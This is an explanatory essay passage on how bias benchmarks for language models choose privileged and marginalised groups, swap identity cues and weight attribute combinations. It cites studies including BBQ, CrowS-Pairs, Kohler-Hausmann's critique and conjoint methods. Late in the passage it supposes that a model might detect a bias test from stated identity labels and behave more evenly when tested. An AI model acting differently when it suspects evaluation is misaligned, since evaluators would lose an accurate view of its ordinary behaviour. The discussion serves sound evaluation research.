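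Suppose a model predicts "will not reoffend" for 60% of women and 50% of men. One standard metric subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's. If men are treated as the privileged group, the result is +10 points, and the model appears to favour the unprivileged group. The same predictions give −10 points if women are treated as privileged, and the model then appears to be biased against the unprivileged group.

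The coding also determines which groups are at the extremes when a test combines attributes. If men are coded as privileged, White men have two privileged values and non-White women have none. AIF360's default codes women as privileged, so White women have two, non-White men have none, and White men and non-White women have one each. Germino and colleagues' own measure avoids this problem because it takes the gap between the subgroups with the largest and smallest prediction errors, regardless of which groups are labelled privileged.

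The privileged age group also differs between benchmarks. The humour benchmark puts "young" in the privileged pool, and the CrowS-Pairs example about the beach treats old people as disadvantaged. In the German Credit data, AIF360 makes people aged 25 and over privileged and labels them "Old". A 30-year-old would therefore be privileged as "old" in the German Credit data and could be privileged as "young" in the humour benchmark. Each choice makes sense in its own setting, but it is a mistake to carry a label from one setting to the other, since lenders may distrust people with short credit histories while employers may pass over people close to retirement.

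Country matters at least as much. The humour benchmark treats Christianity as the privileged religion, which is reasonable for the United States. In India, about 80% of people are Hindu and about 2% are Christian, so a test of how a model treats Indian users would need to replace Christians with Hindus in the privileged pool. Caste is a harder problem because neither CrowS-Pairs nor BBQ includes it among its nine categories, although India's constitution names it alongside religion, race and sex as a ground on which the state may not discriminate. Translating either benchmark into Hindi would not reveal whether a model gives worse advice to Dalits, the people whom the caste system treated as untouchable.

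Parrish and colleagues warn against using BBQ scores as evidence about other cultures, but people who see a score on a leaderboard can easily miss that warning. Branford and Kraft (2026) report in *The Benchmark Trap* that elite Western institutions produced most of the popular question-answering benchmarks examined in an earlier analysis. They argue that any dataset is likely to reflect its creators' concerns.

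### Groups that fit neither pool

The humour benchmark lists "Asian" as marginalised. Asian Americans face hostility and stereotypes, but they also have a higher median household income than White Americans, and some stereotypes about them seem flattering. One CrowS-Pairs item describes Asian people as "usually good at math" and White people as "usually ok". A hiring test might show a model favouring Asian candidates for engineering jobs and passing them over for management, and neither the "privileged" nor the "marginalised" label would predict both results.

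Jews are a difficult case for a different reason. Many antisemitic stereotypes attribute too much power to Jews. BBQ, for example, includes templates about greed and dual loyalties. A model that has absorbed these stereotypes might describe a Jewish character as rich and successful, and a test of competence or status could score that description as favourable treatment.

Atheists are a distrusted minority in much of the United States, while in China the ruling Communist Party requires its members to be atheists. Even within one country, the evidence from models is mixed. In the humour benchmark, refusals barely differed between Christians joking about atheists and atheists joking about Christians.

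Many people also have values from both pools. A rich Black man and a poor White man each have one privileged and one marginalised value across race and wealth, and the two pools provide no way to rank them. Counting marginalised values would rank them equally, but this assumes that race and wealth affect the model's output equally, which is something a benchmark should test.

Putting unlike groups into one pool hides differences between them. If a model refuses requests from Black users 10 percentage points more often than those from White users, and requests from Asian users 10 points less often, a pool that draws equally on Black and Asian users shows no gap. In real data, the largest group dominates the pool's average. The version of the COMPAS data in Responsibly, another fairness library, has 4,069 people who are not White: 3,175 African American, 509 Hispanic, 343 "Other", 31 Asian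 and 11 Native American. If a model's rate of favourable predictions for the Asian defendants rose by 50 points, the average for the pool would rise by only 0.4 of a point.

The groups in a pool often combine several smaller groups. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, examine the category "Asian Pacific Islander", which activists introduced in the late 1960s to unite separate groups. It covers Japanese, Indian, Cambodian and Hmong Americans, among others. Wang and colleagues found that the most useful level of detail for training a model depended on the algorithm, but they recommend evaluating on as many groups as the data identifies. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) applies similar reasoning to BBQ, treating 864 questions about transgender people separately from the rest of the gender category to see whether combining them masks bias.

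### Choosing the contrasting group

Even with sensible pools, a designer has to choose which groups to compare. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined this choice in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, as part of an audit of four benchmarks, including CrowS-Pairs. Four of the researchers read tests from each benchmark, listed the pitfalls they found and labelled samples of about 100 tests. Only 3% of the sampled CrowS-Pairs tests had none of the pitfalls, or 7% if basic flaws such as spelling mistakes are ignored. In the best of the four benchmarks, 58% of the sampled tests had none.

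Several of the pitfalls concern the pairing:

- **No difference in power.** One pair contrasts a Scottish horse with an American horse. Another contrasts an Italian estate agent with a Californian one.
- **Groups of different kinds.** One pair replaces "lawyers" with "black people", an occupation with a race. Another contrasts a Latino man with an American man, as if nobody could be both.
- **A default advantaged group.** Crowdworkers often fell back on "white" whatever the first group was. A partial search found "poor" changed to "white" 18 times, "Jew" to "white" 12 times and "mentally ill" to "white" seven times. "Mexicans" became "Christians" once.
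- **Naming a group that people usually leave unnamed.** "The young straight man" is a less natural phrase than "the young gay man", just as "White" is an unusual label in the humour benchmark's prompts.
- **A swap that breaks the sentence.** "Vince was poor so he had very little money" makes sense, but the version with "rich" does not.

The default to "white" is the most serious problem for the two-pool design because it can pair words that describe different attributes. When "white" replaces "poor", each word comes from the right pool, but one describes economic status and the other race. A model's preference between them could be due to either attribute, and the pair implies that White people are not poor.

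Some of these problems have no clean solution. Blodgett and colleagues point out that a pair with a meaningful difference in power usually needs a dominant group, but that naming this group often produces odd text. Parrish and colleagues had this problem with autism, because few people use "allistic", the word for someone who isn't autistic. BBQ therefore contrasts an autistic person with, for example, "a classmate" and relies on readers to infer that the classmate is not autistic. Human checkers consistently made that inference, but the comparison is between a labelled and an unlabelled person, and a model could react to the presence of any label.

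### Tests that do not sort in advance

A designer can avoid sorting groups into privileged and marginalised pools by comparing every value of an attribute with every other. The first task of the humour benchmark does this, and Smith and colleagues do it on a larger scale. They define bias as a difference between groups and leave users to decide which differences are harmful. For each pair of descriptors within an attribute, they test whether a model assigns systematically lower likelihood to sentences with one descriptor than to sentences with the other. The score is the percentage of pairs with a significant difference. For GPT-2, on sentences such as "I love" followed by a group, the score is 78% for a mixed category that includes military, immigration and job status, and 38% for nationality.

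This can turn up biases nobody thought to look for, but the score doesn't show whether the model prefers, for example, soldiers to asylum seekers or the reverse. Some differences may reflect how common a phrase is rather than what the model associates with the group. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. An attribute with 20 values has 190 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold nine or ten of them would look significant by chance.

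Researchers can derive a hierarchy of groups from data without first naming a privileged group. Wang and colleagues argue that the largest gap between any two groups, a common summary measure, can hide whether the same groups always come last, which a ranking can show. Using US census data on outcomes such as income, they ranked subgroups by how many of their members had the favourable outcome, and then by how well a model recognised those members. The two rankings were highly correlated, even for models trained to be fair.

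Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, look instead for the identity that a model assumes when nobody states one. They had GPT-4o write 100 social scenarios, such as an employee asking a supervisor to approve a presentation. Five models (GPT-4o mini and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters) played the responder, who replies to the other person, the subject. Each model answered first with no identities stated, then with one stated for each person, such as an old responder and a young subject. Tan and Lee count nine attributes, but their tables list eight. Pairing every value with every other within those eight gives 111 combinations, and the unlabelled version probably brings the total to the 112 they report.

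They then converted each reply into a vector $e$ that represents its meaning, and measured how far the labelled reply was from the unlabelled one:

$$C = 1 - \frac{e_{\text{label}} \cdot e_{\text{none}}}{|e_{\text{label}}|\,|e_{\text{none}}|}.$$

The identity with the smallest average distance is the model's "default persona". Separately, GPT-4o mini judged whether the labelled or the unlabelled reply was more helpful, honest and harmless. The table gives the results for the responder, with the number of models out of five in brackets.

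| Attribute | Closest to the unlabelled reply | Highest quality | Lowest quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | middle-aged (4) | middle-aged (3) | old (4) |
| Disability | able-bodied (5) | able-bodied (3) | mentally disabled (4) |
| Gender | male (2), female (2) | non-binary (3) | male (5) |
| Nationality | native-born (4) | immigrant (4) | native-born (3) |
| Appearance | average-looking (3) | attractive (4) | ugly (5) |
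| Politics | centrist (3) | centrist (3) | conservative (5) |
| Race | White (3) | mixed | Hispanic or White (4) |
| Religion | atheist (4) | Buddhist (3) | atheist (5) |

Tan and Lee summarise the default as a middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, White, atheist man with centrist views. Male was the most common default for the subject, but the evidence for "man" is weak for the responder, because two models were closest to male and two to female. Some of the other labels are bland. "Average-looking" adds almost nothing to a prompt, so a reply that barely changes when it is included is weak evidence that the model's default was average-looking.

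Atheist responders were closest to the default persona in four models but had the lowest quality scores in all five. A design that equated "default" with "privileged" would therefore have got religion backwards, at least on this measure. However, the quality score measures how a model plays a character, not how it treats a user. Tan and Lee illustrate this with three replies from one model, Gemma 2, chosen because the labels changed their meaning most. In these, old responders address young people with words such as "kid" and "honey", and the judge preferred the unlabelled reply each time.

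### The argument over the labels

Many people, including many men, White people and Christians, dispute the claim that those groups are privileged in society. A group's average advantage is also weak evidence about any one member, such as a poor White man in a declining town. The labels can also bias a test towards the harms its designers expect. For example, the humour benchmark's ideology pools have no separate entry for conservatives. Tan and Lee found that conservative responders had the lowest response quality in all five models. A benchmark with those pools could not have found that gap, whether or not it is unfair.

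The argument for labelling groups as privileged or marginalised is that a test of social bias is about power, which neutral names such as "group A" and "group B" leave out. The pair of horses in CrowS-Pairs, for example, is neutral but measures nothing of interest. Parrish and colleagues base BBQ on a definition of harm as reinforcing the subordination of some groups, which requires a view on which groups are subordinate. Blodgett and colleagues add that equal treatment of both sides may be the wrong target if the goal is to reduce harm to minorities, though they want designers to make that decision openly. Removing the labels would still leave a judgement about which groups to include. Eriksson and colleagues conclude from their review that no benchmark is neutral, and Smith and colleagues argue that leaving a group off the list treats it as not worth measuring.

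Both sides have a point, but much of the dispute comes from using "privileged" for several different claims. "Women in this dataset reoffend less often" and "men hold most of the senior jobs in this country" can both be checked, and they support opposite labels for the same attribute. A designer who states which claim a label rests on, and publishes results for each group as well as for the pools, lets readers who disagree regroup the results. Designers can also build power into the scenario instead of the label. In half of Tan and Lee's scenarios, the responder has authority over the subject, as a supervisor does over an employee. For all five models, the variation in response quality between identities was greater in those scenarios, by 9.5% to 55.5%.

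## What does changing an identity label actually change?

Even with well-chosen pools, swapping an identity label isolates the effect of one attribute only if the rest of the prompt keeps its meaning, a condition called separability. Critics of measuring discrimination this way argue that separability fails for race and sex, in tests of both employers and language models.

### Race is not a switch

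Suppose a man and a woman with identical résumés apply for the same jobs, both wear the same skirt to the interview, and employers hire the man less often. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) uses this example to show that a detail can stay the same while its meaning changes. A skirt means something different on a man because expectations about clothing are part of what separates the sexes socially. Whether the employers discriminated by sex depends on what they may fairly expect people to wear, which the experiment can't determine.

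Résumé tests for race have the same problem. To make two candidates equally educated, a researcher might give each a high-school diploma. But segregation and neglect have left many Black neighbourhoods in American cities with worse schools, so an employer may treat the same diploma as a weaker qualification when the candidate is Black. The researcher could name a well-known, mostly White school for the Black candidate, but an employer might suspect that the school had lowered its standards to admit them. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that there is no race-neutral way to present a credential in a racially stratified society.

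Kohler-Hausmann argues that race is a set of social meanings built up by slavery, segregation and immigration law, so it cannot be separated from them. On this account, if a researcher strips away schools, neighbourhoods and expectations to isolate race "alone", only something like skin colour remains. That is a physical trait like freckles, and disliking it would be an odd personal taste. Kohler-Hausmann considers this a deeper problem than the older objection that race cannot be a cause because nobody can change a person's race in an experiment, which is a practical difficulty with workarounds.

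Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, put the objection in terms of causal diagrams. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants got in but only 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the departments that were harder to enter. The usual analysis writes $S$ for sex, $D$ for department and $A$ for admission, and says that sex affects admission both directly and through the choice of department:

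$$D = f(S), \qquad A = g(S, D).$$

To find the direct effect, the analyst imagines sending everyone to one department $d$ and then changing only the sex on the application form:

$$E[A \mid do(S=\text{female}),\, do(D=d)] - E[A \mid do(S=\text{male}),\, do(D=d)].$$

Here $do$ means setting a value by intervention. The calculation assumes *modularity*, meaning that breaking the link between sex and department leaves the function $g$ unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that this holds for sex, because many of its supposed effects are part of what gives sex its social meaning. For example, an admissions committee might see a woman who applies to mathematics as exceptional because few women do. If women applied as often as men, she would no longer look exceptional, so $g$ would change.

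Swapping the identity in a prompt is an intervention of this kind. Counterfactual fairness avoids part of the problem by letting an attribute's consequences change with the attribute, but it still requires distinguishing the attribute from its consequences.

Kohler-Hausmann calls tests with matched candidates "important and valuable" and does not want to abandon them. The article takes its title from a 1984 television sketch in which Eddie Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white make-up and gets a newspaper for free. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that the shop would have charged him without the make-up, but a shop that charged only people with freckles would pass the same counterfactual test. We call the first shop's behaviour discrimination and the second's eccentric because of what we know about race. Similarly, tests with matched candidates are convincing because most people already agree that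 candidates with those credentials deserve the same treatment.

The objection is therefore weak for a question such as whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss, where medical opinion is the standard. It is much stronger for the humour benchmark, because there is no agreed standard for how much a model's reading of a joke should change when the speaker and listener swap places.

### Changing the cue instead

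One reply, from Greiner and Rubin's *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), is to study how decision-makers perceive a person instead of what the person is. A researcher can't assign a race to a defendant, but can study what happens when a prosecutor perceives the defendant as belonging to a particular race.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, develop the reply. They treat race as a bundle of elements, such as a name, a dialect and a neighbourhood, some of which a researcher can change. They propose two designs. One exposes people to a racial cue and measures the response. The other compares members of the same group who differ in a single element. An identity swap uses the first design, with a language model in place of the people.

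The reply works better for language models than for employers. A prompt is only text, and replacing "Black" with "White" in it is a precise intervention that anyone can repeat. If $y$ is the output, $c$ the kind of cue and $x$ the rest of the prompt, the effect is

$$\tau_c(x) = E[y \mid x, \text{Black signalled by } c] - E[y \mid x, \text{White signalled by } c].$$

This quantity is well defined whatever race turns out to be. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* argues that it is reasonable to withhold judgement on whether race is a cause, and a researcher who does so can still measure $\tau_c(x)$.

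But this reply limits the conclusion to the effect of one kind of cue in one kind of text. To conclude that "the model treats Black users worse", a researcher has to show that other cues give similar results, or at least that the chosen cue is the one users really give. Pepinsky (2014), who likes the bundle idea, points out in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality* that it changes the conditions under which people encounter and understand race, which seems different from changing race. Kohler-Hausmann adds that the metaphor suggests one can pull out a stick and leave the rest as they were, which won't work if a category has its effects because of how its parts fit together.

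A change in output caused by an identity label is also not necessarily wrongful. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) note that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with "disparate treatment", a legal term for treating someone worse because of race. In court, equating the two could decide a discrimination claim. In a benchmark, it means that a difference in output is scored as bias.

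### Do different cues give the same answer?

Whether one cue can stand in for another is something researchers can test, and Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, ran the largest comparison. They signalled the same identity in six ways:

- a name, in either the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a chat) or the user's message
- a stated label, in either of the same two places
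- an earlier conversation, written either by a real person from the group or by a language model imitating one

The identity labels covered three genders, four racial or ethnic groups and three age bands, one attribute at a time. Seven models answered 1,666 questions about health, law, pay, benefits, politics and personal quarrels, producing more than ten million responses.

Results under one cue correlate with results under another at between 0.91 and 0.96, while results from different models correlate at only 0.68 to 0.88. Much of the agreement between cues probably comes from the questions, so it doesn't show that the cues are interchangeable. If nearly everyone gets a "yes" about chest pain and a "no" about a paper cut, results under two cues will correlate strongly even if one cue favours Black users by three points and the other favours White users by three.

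Whether a model appears to treat groups differently depends heavily on how identity is signalled. Eight tasks and three attributes give 24 comparisons. With names in the system prompt, only one comparison showed a significant difference between groups, which could easily be chance. With a label in the user's message, 20 did, and with real conversations, nine did. For 12 of the 15 comparisons where real conversations showed no difference, at least one other cue showed one. A researcher who used only names would probably have reported that these models are fair, while one who used only stated labels would have reported bias in most comparisons.

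Different cues can also produce gaps in opposite directions. In one task, models judge quarrels from a Reddit forum and are scored on how often they agree with the forum's verdict. They tended to agree more often for Black users than for White users when the cue was a conversation history, but less often when it was a stated label. The order also reversed between these cues in a task where models write about political issues and are scored on how negative the writing is towards the issue.

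Real conversations are the most natural of the six cues but the least controlled in this experiment. Weeber and colleagues used only five conversations per group and did not control their topics. A gap between Black and White users could therefore come from the topics those ten people chose.

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took 8,011 chats by 1,396 people from PRISM, a dataset that records its users' demographics. They placed each chat before every question in a set on medicine, law, benefits, politics and pay. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B then answered each question as if it were the user's next message. For each question, Kearney and colleagues tested whether the answers differed between demographic groups, controlling for conversation type and usually for other demographics. Weeber and colleagues later drew on the same questions.

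Llama 3's answers differed significantly between Black and White users on almost half the medical questions, when chance alone would give about 5%. The share would probably be lower for ordinary medical questions, because Kearney and colleagues picked the ones on which each model was least certain. The differences that were consistent across questions were smaller. Both models tended to send non-White users to the doctor more often than White users, except for people of mixed ethnicity. They also recommended lower starting salaries for non-White users, but the largest salary gap by ethnicity or gender was just over $400.

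This design is no longer an identity swap, because it compares different people who said different things instead of rewriting each conversation as its author would have written it with a different race. Most of PRISM's Black users are from Africa, so the results provide little evidence about Black Americans in particular. Some users may also have stated their identity outright. The design is more realistic because it keeps the whole bundle of traits associated with race together, but for the same reason it can't show which of those traits the model responded to.

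Two experiments found opposite effects of age. In Weeber and colleagues' experiment, models told older users to see a doctor over ten percentage points more often and recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for them, but only if the prompt stated the user's age. In Kearney and colleagues' experiment, models were less likely to advise older users to see a doctor and recommended lower salaries for them. A plausible explanation is that a stated age of 60 suggests experience and health risks, while a chat by a 60-year-old might just suggest a certain way of writing. The studies also used different models, which may explain part of the difference.

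*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías) crosses stated profiles with dialects. The model has to finish Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. The stated profile describes a Black, White or Singaporean male sales executive who needs help. The dialect version has no profile, and its instruction is written in African American Vernacular English or Singapore English. Plain standard English serves as both the White "dialect" and the control.

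Of the two models, Qwen3-VL-8B never refused, while Gemma 3 12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse users who stated that they were Black than users who stated that they were White. The gap nearly disappeared when dialect signalled the identity instead. Haq and Saldías also measured how much more negative a completion was than the Wikipedia original. Compared with the White versions, completions were slightly less negative for users who stated that they were Black or Singaporean, and slightly more negative for users who wrote in the dialect. These differences were at most 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their direction depended on whether users stated their identity or wrote in dialect.

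Haq and Saldías argue that identity words set off safety filters, which dialect bypasses. But of the 1,743 responses counted as refusals, only 38 were outright refusals. The rest were replies such as requests for the full prompt, which may just mean that the model failed to treat the prompt as a sentence to finish. The stated and dialect versions also differ in more than how they signal identity, because only the stated profile mentions a job. The comparison between a stated Black profile and a stated White one is cleaner, because only one word differs.

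Weeber and colleagues suggest that a stated label has so much more effect than a name or a chat because the model treats it as a request to personalise the answer. People seldom mention their race before asking a question unless they think it matters, so a model trained on human writing may learn to treat it as relevant. Weeber and colleagues also suggest that the user's message has more influence than the system prompt because it comes later, although they note that Neumann and colleagues had earlier found more bias from system prompts.

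Changing the identity label may affect a model's answers more than what it has learned. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 the same factual questions under 18 stated identities, and its accuracy varied by up to 3.8%. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell true answers from false ones. The probe's accuracy stayed between 86% and 87% for every identity, so the activations apparently still contained the information needed for a correct answer when the model gave a wrong one. This fits the idea that the model adapts its answers to the user's stated identity, though a probe for truth would not detect other internal changes.

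### What a neutral sentence controls for

Adding any cue changes a prompt, whichever group it names. On the Reddit quarrels, every cue that Weeber and colleagues tried lowered accuracy compared with no cue, by up to seven points. The effect was larger in the dialect study, where the control, with no profile, drew 95 indirect refusals. The stated Black profile drew 630, while the stated White and Singaporean profiles averaged 424. Most of the increase therefore came from adding a profile at all, but comparing "I'm Black" only with no profile would have made the whole increase look like an effect of race.

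One way to separate these effects is to use a neutral disclosure, a sentence about the user that has the same form as the identity label but names no demographic group. *CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models respond to people in distress, used "I'm a student" and "I'm a teacher".

They started with real social media posts: 654 from a Reddit forum that expressed suicidal thoughts, 153 from the same source that expressed loneliness without suicidal content, and 500 from a separate self-harm dataset. They excluded posts that already mentioned race, religion, sexuality, gender identity, disability or immigration status. They made 16 versions of each post. Nine opened with a sentence disclosing a marginalised identity, four with a majority identity and two with a neutral disclosure, and one had no added sentence. Six models replied to every version, under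 both a plain prompt asking for empathy and a longer one written with a clinician.

Under the plain prompt, the added sentence barely affected safety. Refusal rates after marginalised and majority disclosures differed by no more than two percentage points in all but one case, and models recognised suicide risk and offered crisis resources at nearly the same rates. However, the models' explanations for the distress did change. When a post opened with "I'm White", one model's reply referred to the writer's "financial worries". When the same post opened with "I'm an immigrant", the reply referred instead to worry about "your immigration status", although the writer had said nothing about it.

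A second model, GPT-5-nano, labelled whether each reply presumed that the writer's identity caused the distress. One of the researchers checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 49. On the Reddit posts about suicidal thoughts, 4.6% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's replies contained this presumption after marginalised disclosures, compared with 0.5% after majority ones. The rates for Qwen3.5-9B were almost the same, while Phi-4-mini's replies rarely contained it. Across all six models, the rates were 1.9% and 0.2%. The gap was wider for the posts about loneliness, where the rates were 5.8% and 0.3%.

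Students and teachers often have stressful lives, yet models attributed distress to being a student in only 0.5% of replies and to being a teacher in 0.4%. These neutral disclosures rule out the simplest explanation, that a model attributes distress to whatever the writer mentions first. With no added sentence, the rate was 0.6%. Those posts stated no identity, so the 0.6% must come from mistakes by the judge or from models that assumed an identity, which makes it a useful measure of noise. For Gemini, the rate with no disclosure was 1.7%. Its rate with marginalised disclosures was about 2.9 points higher than that, and 4.1 points higher than with majority disclosures.

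The two neutral sentences both name ordinary occupations, whereas several of the marginalised labels name groups that people often discuss in connection with hardship. The comparison therefore can't rule out that models blame any circumstance that sounds difficult. Sentences such as "I'm divorced" or "I'm unemployed" would test this. If models blame those circumstances too, the problem would be a general tendency to jump to conclusions, which affects some groups more because of what people write about them.

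Calling these replies a fault also takes a moral judgement, much as Kohler-Hausmann would expect. Discrimination contributes to distress in many marginalised groups, and a reply that mentions it might sometimes be right. Goel and colleagues accept this, but argue that a pattern across a population doesn't explain why one person is suffering, and that a supportive reply should ask before assuming. The clinician's prompt suggests that models can do this, since attribution on the Reddit posts about suicidal thoughts fell to 0.3%. Models also mentioned identity less in general, which may be a loss for writers who wanted it acknowledged.

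### Nine labels against four

The marginalised and majority lists are of different lengths and do not cover the same attributes. These are the attribution rates for the Reddit posts about suicidal thoughts, over all six models:

| Attribute | Marginalised disclosures | Majority disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | gay 1.6%, lesbian 1.2%, bisexual 0.9% | straight 0.3% |
| Gender identity | trans 3.5% | cisgender 0.2% |
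| Race or ethnicity | Black 2.1%, Latino 1.0% | White 0.2% |
| Religion | Muslim 0.3% | Christian 0.1% |
| Disability | disabled 1.4% | none |
| Immigration | immigrant 5.1% | none |

"Immigrant" is one of the nine marginalised labels but accounts for 30% of the attributions that follow them. Without it, the average attribution rate falls from 1.9% to 1.5%, and Gemini's falls from 4.6% to 3.4%. No version included "I was born here", so the data can't show how much of the immigrant figure is due to being an immigrant and how much to raising the subject of immigration.

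A fairer average would use only the four attributes that have both privileged and marginalised labels, and weight them equally. This gives rates of about 1.6% and 0.2%. A gap remains, so the unequal lists make it larger but do not create it. The average still combines groups with very different results. The rate for trans writers is 3.3 percentage points higher than for cisgender writers. The rate for Muslim writers is lower than when no identity is disclosed, so these posts show no sign of this bias against them.

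A benchmark that counted referrals to identity-specific resources as helpful would also rank the groups quite differently from one that counted unsupported explanations. Models were most likely to blame distress on identity when the writer was an immigrant, but they offered immigrants an identity-specific resource in fewer than 3% of replies. On the two suicide and self-harm datasets, they offered gay, lesbian, bisexual and trans writers such a resource in 15% to 28% of replies, most often a referral to a specialist helpline.

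### Is "I'm White" an ordinary thing to write?

Naming a majority group is awkward in these disclosures too, as it was in the humour benchmark and BBQ. Some replies to "I'm Christian" used "Christian" as the writer's name, and Goel and colleagues excluded those replies from the attribution count.

"I'm White" may also give a model less information than "I'm Black" does. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models everyday questions with no demographic clues, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked them to infer who had written each one. Some models, including GPT-5, usually declined. When models did guess a race, they nearly always chose White over Black, the only two options. If a model already assumes that a user is White, the label adds little information, and its main effect may be to suggest that race is relevant to the conversation. There is a small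 hint of this in the dialect study, where the stated White profile drew 15 of the 38 outright refusals, more than any other version.

Comparing "I'm Black" with no sentence is closer to how people write than comparing it with a majority label, but it would still need a neutral disclosure alongside it. Goel and colleagues test all of these versions, which makes their main result more convincing than a single swap would. On average, models blamed the marginalised identities more often, whether the comparison was with majority labels, neutral ones or no label. None of these studies measures how often users write any of these sentences, which would be worth knowing before using the size of the gap to estimate what happens in real chats.

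A stated label might also lead a model to detect a bias test. The model would then probably treat groups alike, and a benchmark built on stated labels would miss bias that appears in ordinary use. Stated labels produced the most differences between groups in the models Weeber and colleagues tried, which is evidence against this. But those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be better at detecting a test. Haq and Saldías found milder completions for stated Black and Singaporean profiles, which could equally result from test detection or from a simple reaction to identity words. For models that write out their reasoning, researchers could check whether it mentions a test, then compare the gap between groups in replies where it does and replies where it doesn't.

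## What happens when attributes are drawn independently?

Most of the cue experiments above change one attribute at a time. A benchmark that gives each person several attributes needs a rule for combining them. The simplest rule is independent sampling, which draws each attribute without regard to the others, usually with an equal chance for every value.

When attributes are drawn independently, 1,000 profiles with two races and two levels of wealth will include about 250 of each combination, so no comparison depends on a handful of cases. Independent sampling also lets researchers separate the attributes' effects, which they can't do with the humour benchmark's complex profiles because all ten attributes change together.

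Drawing attributes independently also keeps a model's stereotypes out of the choice of attributes. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave GPT-4o 826 sets of answers to a personality test and asked it to invent a person to match each one. About 99% of these people were White. When the researchers changed the answers to maximise psychoticism, a trait that covers aggression and disregard for convention, the share of non-binary people rose from 29% to 89%. A benchmark that used people invented this way would include hardly anyone who isn't White, and would make the effects of gender hard to separate from those of personality.

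The problem with independent sampling is that a profile's share of the benchmark is unrelated to its share of the population. A surgeon who lives in poverty, or who never finished school, counts as much as a well-paid one. The problem grows with the number of attributes. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 2,000 combinations of 26 attributes, checked them by hand, and rejected 856 (43%) as incomplete or inconsistent.

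### What conjoint experiments show

Political scientists know this problem from *conjoint experiments*, in which survey respondents compare profiles, such as two election candidates, with randomised attributes. An identity-conditioned benchmark with several attributes is much the same experiment, with a language model as the respondent.

The usual result of a conjoint experiment is the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE). This is the effect of changing one attribute, averaged over all the combinations of the others. Write $t$ for one combination of the other attributes, $\tau(t)$ for the effect of changing race in a profile with those attributes, and $p(t)$ for the weight that $t$ receives. Then

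$$\text{AMCE} = \sum_t \tau(t)\,p(t).$$

The average effect depends on how the profiles are weighted. Suppose a model's replies show a race effect of 10 points among poor profiles and 2 points among rich ones. If half the profiles are poor, the average is 6 points. If 15% of the population is poor, the population average is 0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 2 = 3.2 points. The benchmark average is nearly twice the population average, even though the model is the same.

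A population-weighted average depends on the choice of population. If 25% of Black people in this example are poor, the average effect over Black people's circumstances is 4 points, which better measures how much Black users lose. Population weights can also hide harm to small groups. A 10-point effect among poor people is worth knowing about however few they are, so a benchmark should report the separate effects as well as any average.

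With $p^*$ for the population weights and $p^U$ for equal ones, the gap between the two averages is

$$\sum_t \tau(t)\,[p^*(t) - p^U(t)].$$

If the effect is the same in every profile, the equally weighted average matches the population-weighted average, because both sets of weights add up to one. Equal weights therefore mislead only when the effect varies between profiles and the population is far from uniform.

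*Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) reviewed conjoint studies published in political science journals from 2014 to 2018. Of these, 88% used uniform distributions, and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason in the main text for the distribution they chose. The researchers who defined the AMCE in 2014 had suggested uniform weights as a default.

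To see how much drawing attributes independently matters, de la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Ono and Burden on voters' treatment of women. Its 1,583 respondents each judged ten pairs of candidates, who varied in 13 attributes. Two-thirds of the Republican candidates were pro-choice or neutral on abortion, compared with only three of the 296 Republicans in the 115th Congress.

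With uniform weights, being a woman had almost no effect for candidates for Congress (−0.09 percentage points). The effect was −1.98 points with the attributes of real Republican legislators and +5.69 points with those of real Democrats, so the uniform average had hidden two opposite effects. For presidential candidates, the estimate of −2.42 points barely changed with the weights, because the effect of gender hardly depended on the other attributes.

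The figures for Congress need some caution because they come from simulated answers. The original survey used uniform profiles, so de la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a model to its data and simulated how people would have responded to realistic profiles. They also estimated the effects from the original data without simulating a new experiment. For both offices combined, the estimates were −2.87 points with Republican profiles and +2.84 with Democratic ones, but both 95% confidence intervals included zero.

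Party, the most obvious attribute to correct, accounted for less than 20% of the gap between the uniform and realistic estimates for Democratic candidates for Congress. The rest came from many small contributions, such as 1.6 points from candidates' positions on military spending. A benchmark designer who matches the population on wealth but not on age, education or religion may therefore remove only part of the error.

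### How models handle unlikely combinations

Rare profiles do more damage because models treat them differently from other profiles, as Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) found in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*. They call a persona *incongruous* if one of its traits makes another less likely in survey data, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. Such people are common. In one US survey, 44.5% of those who identified as liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

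Liu and colleagues combined a political leaning, race or sex with a stance on a related issue, and prompted seven models to write statements that such a person would make. GPT-4 then classified each statement by which side of the issue it supported. A model's score is the percentage of its statements that support the stance in the prompt.

| Topic | Stance only | Stance typical of the group | Stance unusual for the group |
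|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

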